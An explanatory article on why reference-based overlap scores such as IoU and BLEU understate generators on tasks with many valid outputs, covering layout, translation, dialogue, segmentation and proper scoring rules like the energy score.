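# Why overlap scores such as IoU understate generators when many outputs are correct

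## What is an overlap score, and what makes a task one-to-many?

A generative model, or generator, is a program that takes an input and produces something new, such as a sentence, a picture, a page layout or a piece of code. Any change to a generator might make it better or worse, and nobody can look through thousands of outputs after each change, so the people who build generators compare them using automatic scores.

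Generators are very commonly scored by comparing their outputs with references, which are stored answers, usually made by people. For each input, such as a caption, the generator produces an output, and a formula measures how similar that output is to the reference. The generator's score is the average over a few hundred or a few thousand inputs. Any score based on similarity to one or more references is called a reference-based score. The term is standard, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides metrics into reference-based and reference-free ones. An overlap score is a reference-based score that counts what the output and the reference have in common, such as shared area for boxes or shared word sequences for text and code.

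Scoring an output by its overlap with a reference is sound as long as the input has one correct answer. But many of the inputs people give to generators have lots of correct answers, so a good output can look nothing like the reference and get a low score.

### Intersection over union

For boxes and regions the usual overlap score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area that they cover together. With $A$ as the generated box and $B$ as the reference box,

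$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|-|A\cap B|}$$

The value runs from 0, for boxes with no common area, to 1, for identical boxes.

Suppose a canvas of 100 by 100 units has a reference box for a dog, 40 units wide and 40 high, with its left edge at 10. A model draws a box of the same size 10 units to the right. The two boxes share a strip 30 units wide and 40 high, which is 1,200 square units, and together they cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000. The IoU is 1,200 / 2,000 = 0.6, so a shift of a tenth of the canvas lowers the score by 0.4. At a shift of 20 units the IoU is one third, and at 40 units or more it is 0.

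A layout usually has several boxes, so the scoring program first has to decide which generated box to compare with which reference box. Usually, only boxes with the same label can be paired. If the layout contains three dogs, the program takes the pairing with the highest total IoU, which the Hungarian algorithm finds without trying every combination. Mean IoU is the average IoU over the matched pairs. Say the reference also has a cat, 30 by 30 units, and the model draws the cat's box 10 units too low. That pair scores 600/1,200 = 0.5, and with the dog at 0.6 the layout gets a mean IoU of 0.55. Conventions differ on unmatched boxes, and a strict one counts each as 0. Matching makes the order in which the model lists its boxes irrelevant, but the score still depends on where the boxes are. A related score, maximum IoU, compares whole collections of layouts instead of one generated layout with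 one reference.

### BLEU and FID

BLEU does for text roughly what IoU does for boxes. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed it as a cheap stand-in for human judges of machine translation. It measures the share of the output's short word sequences, from one to four words long, that also occur in a reference, and it lowers the result for outputs that are too short:

$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4}\tfrac14\log p_n\Big)$$

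$p_n$ is the share of the output's sequences of length $n$ that match a reference, and BP is the brevity penalty. If the outputs have total length $c$ and the references have total length $r$, BP is 1 when $c > r$ and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise. Each reference word can match only once, so the output "the the the the the the the" scores 2/7 rather than 7/7 on single words against "The cat is on the mat". Researchers later applied BLEU to code, matching the programming language's symbols instead of words.

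The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is a distance between the statistics of a set of generated images and those of a set of real ones. A program runs both sets through an image-recognition network, takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the network's internal activations for each set, and computes

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

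where $r$ stands for real, $g$ for generated, and lower is better. Layout researchers do the same with a network that they train on layouts. FID is not an overlap score, because it never compares an output with the reference for the same prompt. That spares a good but unusual image a direct comparison with one stored picture. It also means that FID is blind to the prompts: shuffling all the generated images among the prompts leaves it exactly the same.

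### Where the overlap scores came from

The botanist Paul Jaccard used the ratio now called IoU around 1900 to compare lists of plant species, but it came to generation from object detection and segmentation. In detection, a model draws a box around each object in a photograph, such as a car or a person; in segmentation, it labels the pixels. One reference is enough for these tasks because each object has one correct location, and a tolerance covers the few pixels by which careful annotators might differ. The PASCAL VOC challenge, a yearly detection contest that ran from 2005 to 2012, counted a box as correct if its IoU with the annotator's box was above 0.5.

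BLEU has a similar origin. Papineni and colleagues modelled it on word error rate, the standard score in speech recognition, where a recording has essentially one correct transcript. But they wrote that a sentence typically has many "perfect" translations, and Papineni (2002) noted in *Machine Translation Evaluation* that word error rate would do if there were a single gold standard. So they allowed several references per sentence, let matching sequences appear anywhere in the sentence, and asked only that the score be right on average over a whole test set. In their example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points it deserves when all the references happen to read "economy of East Asia". They expected such losses to cancel out in comparisons, because they affect every system alike and the references come from translators with different styles.

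For translation, that assumption was reasonable, at least at the time. BLEU's correlation with human judgements was 0.99 for Chinese to English and 0.98 for Arabic to English. But its absolute scores were strangely low. On about 500 sentences, a human translator scored only 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four. The best of three commercial translation systems scored 0.0930 against two references. BLEU therefore ranked the human first by a wide margin, but gave a competent translation about a quarter of full marks. How far such a score can be trusted for other tasks depends on whether the lost points fall evenly on all systems.

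### Tasks with many correct outputs

A task is one-to-many if one input has several correct outputs. An output is valid if it meets every requirement in the input, even if it doesn't resemble the reference. Constraint satisfaction refers to whether, or how far, an output meets those requirements.

A model that turns captions into layouts of labelled boxes can answer the caption "a dog beside a cat" in many ways. The two animals' boxes must be next to each other, but the dog can be on the left or the right, and both animals can be large or small, in the middle of the canvas or in a corner. *LayoutVAE* (Abdu Jyothi, Durand and colleagues) calls the step from a text to a scene a "one-to-many mapping" and gives an example from COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs: 869 of its training images have exactly the labels person, sea and surfboard. Each of those images is a correct answer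 to the same input. In the paper's test of five models that generate boxes from label sets, the best reached a mean IoU of 0.20 with the real layouts, far below the 0.5 that counts as a hit in detection. Some of that gap must come from bad layouts and some from good layouts that differ from the photograph, but the mean IoU doesn't show how much comes from each.

When the same caption is the prompt for a text-to-image model, the output can vary in everything that was open in the layout, and also in the breeds, the light, the camera angle, and whether it is a photograph or a drawing.

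Programs are a less obvious case of a one-to-many task. Suppose the description is "a function that returns the second-largest number in a list". One programmer sorts the list and takes the second number from the top. Another goes through the list once, keeping the two largest numbers so far. The two programs may hardly share a line, but both are valid, which is easy to confirm by running them on a few lists (unit tests). The description also doesn't specify what the function should return for the list 5, 5, 3. The answer is 5 or 3 depending on how you read "second-largest", so even the program's behaviour isn't fully determined.

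Diversity is how much a generator's outputs for the same input differ from one another. A layout model that puts the dog on the left in half of its attempts and on the right in the other half is more diverse than one that returns the same layout every time. Diversity is separate from validity. A model that scatters boxes at random is very diverse but mostly wrong, and a model with a single good layout for each caption can be right every time with no diversity.

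All of these tasks are one-to-many because the input leaves out information that would determine the output. The caption "a dog beside a cat" allows many layouts. A longer request might specify a dog in a box 40 by 40 units with its top left corner at (10, 40), and a cat in a box 30 by 30 units with its top left corner at (60, 50). The model and the type of output are the same, but now exactly one layout is valid, so IoU with that layout measures constraint satisfaction, or how closely the model followed the instructions. Other requests fall in between, such as "a dog to the left of a cat", which rules out roughly half of the layouts that the original caption allowed. Even the longer request specifies only the layout, and an image generator that receives it must still choose the breeds and the light. IoU is therefore a fair test of where the generator put the animals, but a pixel-by-pixel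 comparison with a stored picture is still unfair.

Whether a task is one-to-many is separate from whether it is open-ended. Carro and colleagues call a task closed-ended if the model picks from a fixed set of options, and open-ended if it generates something new. The request with coordinates is open-ended in their sense, since the model has to generate the boxes, but it has one right answer.

### Early warnings in translation and dialogue

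Researchers in machine translation ran into the problem almost as soon as they tried to score by overlap. Miller and Beebe-Center (1956), in *Some Psychological Methods for Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, scored a translation by the share of words in a "criterion" translation that also appeared in it. They had five people who knew both languages well translate a German sentence. All five translations seemed good, but they scored between 0.73 and 0.86. Miller and Beebe-Center suspected that a human grader works from "a rather vague set of translations" that are all about equally acceptable, so they pooled the words of six criterion translations. This raised the ceiling from about 0.86 to about 0.95. The ranking of the students they were scoring did not change significantly, an early hint that scores can be too low for everyone and still rank people correctly.

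Thompson (1991), in *Automatic Evaluation of Translation Quality*, argued that the range of acceptable translations is usually so large that comparison with one standard obviously would not work. Thompson collected 44 English translations of three short French paragraphs, and no two were identical. White and Taylor (1998), in *A Task-Oriented Evaluation Metric for Machine Translation*, also started from the problem that there is no one "right" translation. They proposed judging a translation by which tasks it is good enough for, from discarding irrelevant documents up to publication.

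By 2012 it was common knowledge that a sentence can have many correct translations. Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, described translation as a "1-to-n mapping" and complained that nobody had estimated n. They had annotators build up alternative English translations phrase by phrase for Arabic and Chinese sentences that averaged 24 words. When they pooled the annotators' work, the median sentence had more than 20 billion translations. These sets were still incomplete, since an independent human translation differed from the nearest one in the set by 19% of its words on average for Arabic and 34% for Chinese.

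Dialogue made the problem much more obvious. In the early 2010s researchers began to train chatbots on conversations and score the replies with BLEU, as if each reply were a translation of the message before it. Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015), in *deltaBLEU*, wrote of tasks with "intrinsically diverse targets" and observed that BLEU had worked less well outside translation because other tasks have more plausible outputs. In an example from Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, someone suggests going to see a movie. In the reference, the friend refuses and wants to do something active. A model's reply accepts and mentions that a film about Turing is out, which is reasonable but gets a BLEU score of 0. Across real data, they found that BLEU and similar scores correlated only weakly with human ratings for chat on Twitter, and not at all for technical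 support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system.

The name "one-to-many" in dialogue goes back to *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi, 2017). The paper explains that many factors decide what a person says next, such as their hobbies, and that most of these factors are absent from the conversation so far. Each setting of the hidden factors leads to a different valid reply. The same explanation fits the dog and the cat. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) discusses the "one-to-many response problem" and credits the 2017 paper. In its example, a caller reports a break-in to an emergency operator. In the stored reply the operator asks when it happened, but an operator could just as well ask whether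 anyone is hurt.

Chitale, Shetye and colleagues (2026) have since measured the difference between translation and dialogue in *One Reference or Many?*. They took datasets with several human answers to each input and used a language model to turn every answer into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They computed an entropy from the similarities between the answers to one input, then divided it by the entropy of a random sample of answers from the same task. A value near 0 means that the answers to an input have essentially the same meaning, and a value near 1 means that they differ about as much as answers to unrelated inputs. The values were 0.15 for translation, 0.35 for paraphrasing, 0.61 for peer review, 0.62 for image captioning, 0.90 for story writing and 0.92 for dialogue.

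The low figure for translation is compatible with the billions of translations that Dreyer and Marcu counted, because the vectors reflect meaning, and billions of wordings of one sentence have nearly the same vector. BLEU compares words, so differences in wording still lower it. The six tasks don't include layout, image or code generation, so their places on this scale are unknown, though the 869 surfboard photographs suggest that layout from only a list of labels would be far from translation.

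## Why does a correct output score low against a single reference?

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Reason out Your Layout*, used a language model to turn captions into boxes on a 512 by 512 pixel canvas. On a canvas of that size, a reference for "a dog beside a cat" might place the dog at (50, 150, 210, 390) and the cat at (270, 150, 430, 390). The numbers give each box's left, top, right and bottom edges, measured from the top left corner of the canvas. Both boxes are 160 pixels wide and 240 high, and they are 60 pixels apart.

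One model draws the same two boxes but puts the cat on the left and the dog on the right. The caption fits this layout just as well. But the scoring program compares each box with the reference box of the same label. The two dog boxes are 60 pixels apart, and so are the two cat boxes, so the mean IoU is 0, the same as for an empty canvas.

Another model keeps the dog on the left but moves both boxes 40 pixels right and 60 pixels down. Each box shares 21,600 square pixels with its reference, out of the 55,200 that they cover together, so mean IoU is 0.39, below the usual threshold of 0.5. Either shift alone would have given 0.6. Two boxes of equal size must share two thirds of their area to reach 0.5, which here allows a shift of 53 pixels sideways, or of 29 pixels sideways and 44 down together. Size matters as much. If the model puts both animals in the reference positions but draws them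 at 70% of the height and width, mean IoU is 0.49.

Chen and colleagues reported that mean IoU computed directly was "extremely low", partly because a caption allows many layouts. So they also scored each layout against a mirror image of the reference and kept the higher result. This raises the swapped layout's score to 0.67 but doesn't help the shifted one. Mirroring can also reward mistakes. One of their sample captions has a dog standing to the left of a parking meter, and a layout with the dog on the right could match the mirrored reference perfectly.

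### The expected score of a generator that is always right

Say a caption has $K$ valid arrangements, and no object's box in one arrangement overlaps its box in another. One of them is the reference, and each is equally likely to be it. A generator always produces one of the $K$, choosing arrangement $i$ with probability $p_i$, and has no way to know which one is the reference. It scores 1 if it hits the reference and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is

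$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\cdot\frac{1}{K}=\frac{1}{K}$$

The $p_i$ add up to 1, so the generator's preferences make no difference. (They do once some arrangements are more common among the references than others, and then repeating the commonest one pays.)

$K$ grows quickly because every choice that the caption leaves open multiplies it. On a canvas divided into four columns and two rows, with one animal to a cell, the pair can stand in the left or right half, in the upper or lower row, and with the dog to the left or right of the cat. These three two-way choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arrangements. Each arrangement puts the dog in a different cell, and the cat too, so no two arrangements overlap. A generator that never makes a mistake has an expected score of 1/8, or 0.125. One more two-way choice would halve that to 0.0625.

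Real layouts don't fall into separate cells, but the result is similar if positions vary smoothly. Take a dog 128 pixels wide, with its size and its height on the canvas fixed, that can stand anywhere along the canvas. Four such dogs fit side by side, which suggests 1/4. If every position is equally likely for both the reference and the output, and $t$ is the distance between the two boxes in dog widths, the expected IoU is

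$$\int_0^1 \frac{1-t}{1+t}\cdot\frac{2(3-t)}{9}\,dt\approx 0.23$$

Only 21% of these correct dogs reach an IoU of 0.5.

Some real instructions leave much more room than this. *ReRef-3D* (Martin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on instructions such as placing a small red block to the left of a green cylinder on a square table. A position counts as to the left if it lies further left of the cylinder than it lies forward or back. With a small cylinder in the middle of an otherwise empty table, more than a dozen non-overlapping positions qualify, so a perfect model would match a stored one less than a tenth of the time. The tables in the tests hold other objects, which reduces the number of positions. Even so, the paper scores a placement by whether the relation holds and whether the object collides with anything or leaves the table, not by distance from the stored position. When three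 people followed the same 100 instructions, 97, 97 and 93 of their placements passed this check.

On such a task, a model can get the top overlap score only by guessing the reference. With eight equally likely arrangements, one random try matches the reference 12.5% of the time, and the best of five independent tries matches it 49% of the time. For *FirePlace*, a system that places objects in 3D scenes, Huang, Bao and colleagues (2025) report the distance from the original placement both as an average over several tries and for the closest try.

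### What does a score of 0.2 mean?

If a share $q$ of a generator's outputs is valid and the invalid ones score 0, the expected score on captions with $K$ valid layouts is $q/K$. A generator that scores 0.2 could therefore be right 20% of the time if each caption has one valid layout, 40% if each has two, 80% if each has four, or 100% if each has five. We can't distinguish a poor generator from a perfect one by this score unless we know $K$, and benchmarks rarely estimate it.

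Published scores are often in this range. Chen and colleagues' best prompt reached a mean IoU of 0.24 on 5,000 captions, even with the mirrored references and looser label matching. Yet the model had found 97.4% of the objects in the reference layouts. *Automatic Text Box Placement for Supporting Typographic Design* (2025) compared three kinds of model, whose average IoUs with the actual designs were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.13. Here too, IoU doesn't separate bad placements from good alternatives.

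Chen and colleagues accept that a single generated layout can be completely different from its reference, but still call mean IoU a reliable measure of how good a layout generator is. The formula partly supports this, because dividing by $K$ doesn't change the order of the generators if $K$ is the same for all of them. In their data, mean IoU and the FID of the resulting images ranked five prompts in the same order except for the bottom two. But both scores improve with similarity to the same photographs, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

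As with BLEU, the argument also requires all systems to lose points evenly. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026), a benchmark that compares models' worked solutions to science problems with stored solutions, includes a case where this fails, a problem about the angular momentum of two rotating masses. One stored solution computes a cross product for each mass, and the other uses the inertia tensor. GPT-5.4, paired with an image model, came closest to the first and Gemini 3.1 Pro to the second, and both got the right answer. If the benchmark had stored only one solution, one of the two models would have lost points for its choice of method.

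Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, measured an effect of this kind on a multilingual benchmark by scoring the same two outputs against different references. Swapping the reference moved one output's F1 score, which measures agreement with the reference out of 100, by 4.95 points and the other's by 2.00, so the gap between them changed by almost 3 points. The cause was an unusually bad reference, partly copied from one of the outputs, so the typical effect may well be smaller.

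### Five reasons for the same low score

An output that scores high nearly coincides with a valid reference, so it is almost certainly valid, but a low score is much harder to interpret. If a generator is right 80% of the time on captions with eight valid arrangements, then out of 100 outputs, on average 10 match the reference, 70 are valid but somewhere else, and 20 are wrong. This means 70 of the 90 outputs that score 0 are valid.

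Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this lopsidedness in speech synthesis, where a program has to decide where a speaker would pause in a sentence. In *LLM-Based Multi-Reference Evaluation for Efficient and Robust Assessment of Phrase Break Annotations*, they collected 1,356 annotations of Korean sentences and had people rate them from 1 to 5. They then compared how often human judges accepted the annotations with how often the annotations exactly matched one expert's version. For bad annotations, the two rates were less than 3 percentage points apart. The exact-match rate was 27 percentage points lower than the judges' acceptance rate for annotations rated 4, and 13 points lower for those rated 5.

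Partial scores are ambiguous too. The five layouts for "a dog beside a cat" in the table below all have a mean IoU of 0.50 against the reference from the start of this section. The scoring program accepts any label that contains the reference's label, pairs each box with at most one other, and divides the total IoU by the number of boxes in whichever layout has more.

| What the model draws | What lowers the score | Does it fit the caption? |
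|---|---|---|
| The dog as in the reference, and a small cat close to its side at (215, 310, 265, 390) | A different valid arrangement | Yes |
| Both animals 53 pixels further right | A small shift | Yes |
| Both boxes as in the reference, but with the label "kitten" on the cat | A different label for the same object | Yes |
| The dog as in the reference, and the cat's box cut into equal halves, "cat's head" and "cat's body" | A wrong match, which pairs the whole cat with half a cat | Yes |
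| The dog as in the reference, and no cat | A real error | No |

The label and matching problems are common in practice. Chen and colleagues describe a reference with one box for "a woman in a blue shirt", where the language model may draw one box for the woman and another for the shirt. Their program links both boxes to the reference box, unlike the program in the table.

Otani, Inoue and colleagues (2024), in *LTSim*, attribute much of the problem to strict one-to-one matching within categories. Their alternative finds the smallest total change that turns one layout into the other. A box can match several others, including boxes in other categories, and position and label each count for half the credit. In the example, the "kitten" layout scores 0.78 and the one without a cat scores 0.67, whereas mean IoU does not distinguish them.

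But it still measures similarity to one layout, which is all Otani and colleagues set out to measure. The swapped layout is valid but scores 0.75. If the model instead leaves the dog in place and draws the cat's box exactly on top of the dog's, the cat isn't beside anything, yet the layout scores 0.87.

### One box that covers two answers

A generator that is never correct can also score as well as one that always is. Suppose the reference boxes are moved together so that they touch, with the dog at (50, 150, 210, 390) and the cat at (210, 150, 370, 390), and the reference is equally likely to be this layout or its swap. A model that picks either layout scores 1 half of the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 0.5. Another model gives both animals the same box, (50, 150, 370, 390), which covers both places. Each reference box fills exactly half of it, so the IoU is 0.5 for both animals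 whichever layout is the reference. This model also averages 0.5, even though its layout is always wrong because the dog and the cat are in the same place.

Counting only IoUs above 0.5 as hits would fix this, because the covering box never scores above 0.5. But the same rule can favor the covering box when the valid positions overlap. Say the input fixes the dog's width at 160 pixels, and its left edge can be at 50 or at 130. A box 240 pixels wide covers both positions and has an IoU of 0.67 with each, so it always passes. A correct box has an IoU of 1 or 0.33, depending on the reference, so it passes only half the time.

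Automatic photo cropping, where a program cuts a photo down to improve its composition, has a case close to the covering box. In *Grid Anchor based Image Cropping*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2019) tested a baseline that returns the whole photo. Any reference crop lies inside the photo, so its IoU with the whole photo is the share of the photo that the photographer kept. On a collection of 950 photos with three sets of reference crops, the whole photo scored 0.82 and 0.83 on two of the sets, above all six earlier methods and Zeng and colleagues' own. Two of the earlier methods beat it on the third set. On another collection, where the experts had cut away more, it scored 0.64 and beat only one of four methods.

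Later work on cropping found more support for IoU. Sheng, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CropReward*, had people compare the crops that 14 systems made of 1,019 photos, with the uncropped photo as a fifteenth candidate. They point out that IoU can give similar scores to a crop that keeps the main subject and one that cuts part of it off. But average IoU with three experts' boxes had a rank correlation with human preferences of 0.62 for general photos and 0.66 for portraits, better than any of the ready-made scoring models they tried. The candidate with the highest average IoU was also people's favourite for 21% of the general photos and 23% of the portraits, compared with about 7% for a random pick.

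Averaging over three experts helps, but the task probably matters too. Good crops of the same photo tend to keep most of it, so they overlap heavily, and one expert's crop is a good guide to where the others are. But two good places for a dog on an empty canvas may not overlap at all.

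## Why do overlap scores favour a generator that always gives the same answer?

In the example with eight equally likely arrangements of the dog and the cat, diversity made no difference to the expected score. In most tasks, diversity lowers the expected score because some valid answers overlap with more of the possible references than others. A generator can raise its expected score by giving only those answers.

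### An average cannot exceed the best single answer

Fix one input, and let $s(y)$ be the expected score of an answer $y$ over all the references that people might have stored for that input. A generator that gives answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$ has the expected score

$$\sum_y p(y)\,s(y)\;\le\;\max_y s(y)$$

A generator that always gives the highest-scoring answer reaches the right-hand side, so no varied generator can beat it. A varied generator can tie it only if all its answers share the top score, as in the example with eight arrangements.

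The argument applies to any score, not just IoU, that rates outputs one at a time and then averages the ratings, including BLEU computed sentence by sentence. It holds only approximately for the usual BLEU, which pools its counts over the whole test set. It does not apply to FID, which rates a whole set of outputs at once.

Suppose photographers put the dog on the left in 60% of the photographs that fit a caption and on the right in the rest, and the two layouts don't overlap. A generator that has learned this perfectly, putting the dog on the left 60% of the time, scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while one that always puts the dog on the left scores 0.6.

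Lowering the first generator's temperature raises its score. Temperature is a setting in many generators that controls how strongly they favour their most likely outputs. Changing it from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, here to 69% and 31%, which raises the score to 0.54. At a temperature of 0, the generator always gives its most likely answer and scores 0.6. A developer who picks the temperature with the best overlap score will therefore tend to remove the diversity from the outputs.

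Forecasting has the same problem. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. One improper rule, used in the 60/40 example, scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. This encourages them to exaggerate the probability of the most likely outcomes. Another improper rule uses the average squared distance between the forecast's possible values and the actual one. Under this rule, an uncertain forecaster does best by reporting the mean as the only possible value.

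### A box that can slide

Overlap scores can favour a generator that always gives the same answer even when no answer is more common than the others. For example, a car on a stretch of road twice its length can be represented by a box of width 1 and fixed height whose left edge may lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Every placement is equally valid and equally likely to be the reference. Two placements a distance $d$ apart share a width of $1-d$ and together cover $1+d$, so their IoU is $(1-d)/(1+d)$.

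A perfect sampler picks its placements at random from the whole range, exactly as the references arise. The distance between its answer and the reference has density $2(1-d)$, so its expected score is

$$\int_0^1\frac{1-d}{1+d}\cdot 2(1-d)\,dd = 8\ln 2-5\approx 0.545$$

Another generator always puts the car in the middle, with its left edge at 0.5. It is never more than half a car's width from the reference, and every distance up to that is equally likely, so it gets

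$$\int_0^{1/2}\frac{1-d}{1+d}\cdot 2\,dd = 4\ln 1.5-1\approx 0.622$$

Always parking in the middle scores best because a car there has an IoU of at least one third with every possible reference, while cars at opposite ends of the road have an IoU of 0. Always parking at the far left would score only 0.386, but any fixed position between about 0.21 and 0.79 scores higher than the perfect sampler.

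This advantage is big enough to hide mistakes. If the generator biased towards the middle misses the road completely in 12% of its outputs, it still scores 0.88 × 0.622 = 0.547, slightly more than a generator that is never wrong and covers the full range of correct answers.

### Giving credit for variety

The theory of proper scoring rules also offers a repair. Draw several outputs for the same input, take their average distance from the reference, and subtract half of their average distance from one another. With $d = 1-\mathrm{IoU}$ as the distance, $y$ as the reference, and $X$ and $X'$ as two independent outputs, the score is

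$$\mathbb{E}\,d(X,y)-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,d(X,X')$$

Lower scores are better. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) explains that a forecast collapsed to a single point would minimise the first term, while the second term rewards forecasts that express uncertainty. Gneiting and Raftery's energy score is the same formula with the sign reversed, applied to distances between vectors. It generalises a score that atmospheric scientists use for weather forecasts.

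On the road, the perfect sampler's outputs are on average 0.455 from the reference and 0.455 from one another, so it scores 0.455 − 0.227 = 0.227 (the last digit is off because of rounding). The generator that always puts the car in the middle scores 0.378, with nothing subtracted because its outputs are all the same. The perfect sampler now has the better, lower score.

| Generator | Mean IoU (higher is better) | Repaired score (lower is better) | Valid outputs |
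|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the road, at random | 0.545 | 0.227 | All |
| Always in the middle | 0.622 | 0.378 | All |
| Always at the far left | 0.386 | 0.614 | All |
| One of two fixed places, 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.566 | 0.268 | All |
| Off the road, in a different place each time | 0 | 0.5 | None |

The repaired score subtracts half the average distance between outputs. In the 60/40 example, this makes the score best for a generator that puts the dog on the left exactly 60% of the time. If we subtracted the whole average distance, the best share would be 55%, so the score would reward more variety than the photographs have. If we subtracted nothing, the best share would be 100%.

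Gneiting and Raftery prove that the formula is proper if the distance is a negative definite kernel, meaning that $\sum_{i,j}a_ia_j\,d(x_i,x_j)\le 0$ for any outputs $x_i$ and any weights $a_i$ that sum to zero. If a distance lacks this property, the formula can be improper. The distance 1 − IoU between two regions has the property. A mean IoU computed after finding the best pairing of several objects with the same label may not, because choosing the best pairing doesn't always preserve it.

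The repair needs only one reference per input if the test has many inputs, but it needs at least two outputs per input. The average distance should cover only pairs of different outputs, because counting each output's zero distance from itself would make a small sample look less varied than it is. With four outputs, the average would be a quarter too low.

Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2018), in *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images*, used 1 − IoU in this way for medical scans. Four radiologists had each marked the abnormal tissue in scans of lungs, and they sometimes disagreed on whether there was any. Kohl and colleagues wanted a model that produces the range of plausible markings, and compared the two sets with the generalised energy distance:

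$$D^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,d(X,Y)-\mathbb{E}\,d(X,X')-\mathbb{E}\,d(Y,Y')$$

Here $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent references. This score is twice the expected repaired score minus the average distance between references. That distance is the same for every generator, so subtracting it doesn't affect the ranking, but it makes the best possible value 0. In the road example, the perfect sampler gets 0 and the car in the middle gets 0.30.

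Their model beat all the alternatives they tried when each drew 4, 8 or 16 markings per scan. They also built a test in which they knew the right frequencies. They randomly renamed some categories in labelled street photographs, such as "sidewalk" to "sidewalk 2" with probability 8/17, and checked whether models learned to use the new names at the same rates. The distance is still in use, and *Diffusion Based Ambiguous Image Segmentation* (2025) calls it the most significant metric for ambiguous segmentation.

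### Where the repair falls short

A proper score guarantees that the perfect sampler comes first, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible order among the other generators. In the table, the generator that always misses the road beats the one that always chooses the far left, although every output of the second is valid. The problem grows with the number of valid answers. With eight arrangements of the dog and the cat, the perfect sampler gets 0.44 (lower is better), a generator that repeats one valid arrangement gets 0.875, and one that scatters boxes over the wrong places gets about 0.5.

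*A Hierarchical Probabilistic U-Net for Modeling Multi-Scale Ambiguities* (2019) found the energy distance inadequate when a model's outputs match the references poorly, because it then "unduly rewards sample diversity". *Improving Aleatoric Uncertainty Quantification in Multi-Annotated Medical Image Segmentation with Normalizing Flows* (2021) explains that this happens because the distances between outputs then dominate the result. *Ambiguous Medical Image Segmentation using Diffusion Models* (2023) warns that this could be dangerous with medical images, and proposes a score that also includes how well the best output matches a reference.

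The 2019 paper's alternative is Hungarian-matched IoU. It duplicates outputs and references until there are equally many of each, pairs each output with a different reference to maximise the total IoU, and averages over the pairs. Every bad output then lowers the score. Some later work, including *Ambiguity-aware Truncated Flow Matching for Ambiguous Medical Image Segmentation* (2025), reports both measures. But the matched score needs several references per input. One of the two datasets in the 2021 paper had only one reference per image, so there the paper averaged the IoU of all outputs, which favours repetition.

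A generator can also do well on the repaired score with a few stored answers. In the table, choosing between two fixed places gets 0.268, which closes almost three quarters of the gap between the car in the middle and the perfect sampler. Three evenly spaced places get 0.246. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) lists among the criticisms of the energy score that it can fail to distinguish a good range of forecasts from a very sparse one. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (2020) shows more generally that a model can score well on any such measure estimated from a test sample by memorising a set of outputs not much larger than that sample.

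The repaired score rewards a generator for matching how often people choose each answer. That is the right aim for a model of how radiologists disagree, but someone who wants one good poster may not care whether the generator could have made others.

### Best-of-k scoring

Another way to avoid penalising variety is to draw $k$ outputs for each input and score only the one closest to the reference, known as best-of-$k$. *Tyche* (2024) reports a best-of-$k$ Dice score, which is similar to IoU, and the generalised energy distance for a segmentation model that proposes several candidates. The closest attempt that Huang and colleagues report for *FirePlace* is also a best-of-$k$ result.

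In the road example, best-of-k scoring reverses the ranking at k = 2. The perfect sampler scores 0.687 with two samples and 0.838 with five, while the generator that always picks the middle scores 0.622 for any k.

But the score ignores the other $k-1$ outputs, however bad they are. With eight equally likely arrangements, a generator that is valid a share $q$ of the time hits the reference at least once in $k$ tries with probability

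$$1-\Big(1-\frac{q}{8}\Big)^k$$

A generator that varies its outputs but gets half of them wrong scores 0.18 with three tries and 0.998 with a hundred, while a generator that repeats one valid arrangement scores 0.125. Extra tries can also make up for errors. A generator that is right half the time scores 0.48 with ten tries, and one that is always right scores 0.49 with five, so we can't compare two best-of-k results unless $k$ is the same. A user who asks for one layout gets a random try, not the one closest to a stored answer that the user has never seen.

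Best-of-k is also insensitive to how often each answer appears. If $k$ is large enough, a generator that puts the dog on the right once in twenty tries scores almost as well as one that does so half the time. Kohl and colleagues note that models that learn only from their closest prediction may likewise capture a diverse set of answers, but are not equipped to learn the frequency of each one.

### The averaging problem in training

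Training can also favour a single answer, even one that nobody would accept. *Diverse Multimedia Layout Generation with Multi Choice Learning* (Nguyen, Nepal and Kanhere, 2021) gives the example of posters, where some designers put the logo at the top left and others at the bottom right, and both are correct. A network that makes one prediction and learns by minimising its squared error will settle on the average, a logo in the centre of the page. This is also the forecaster's best reply under the improper squared-distance rule. IoU would not reward this answer, since a small logo in the centre doesn't overlap either corner.

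LayoutMCL builds a layout one object at a time and has ten predictors for each object's box. It trains them with a winner-takes-all loss, meaning that for each training example, only the predictor whose box is closest to the real one learns. One predictor can then specialise in the top left and another in the bottom right, so neither has to average the two positions.

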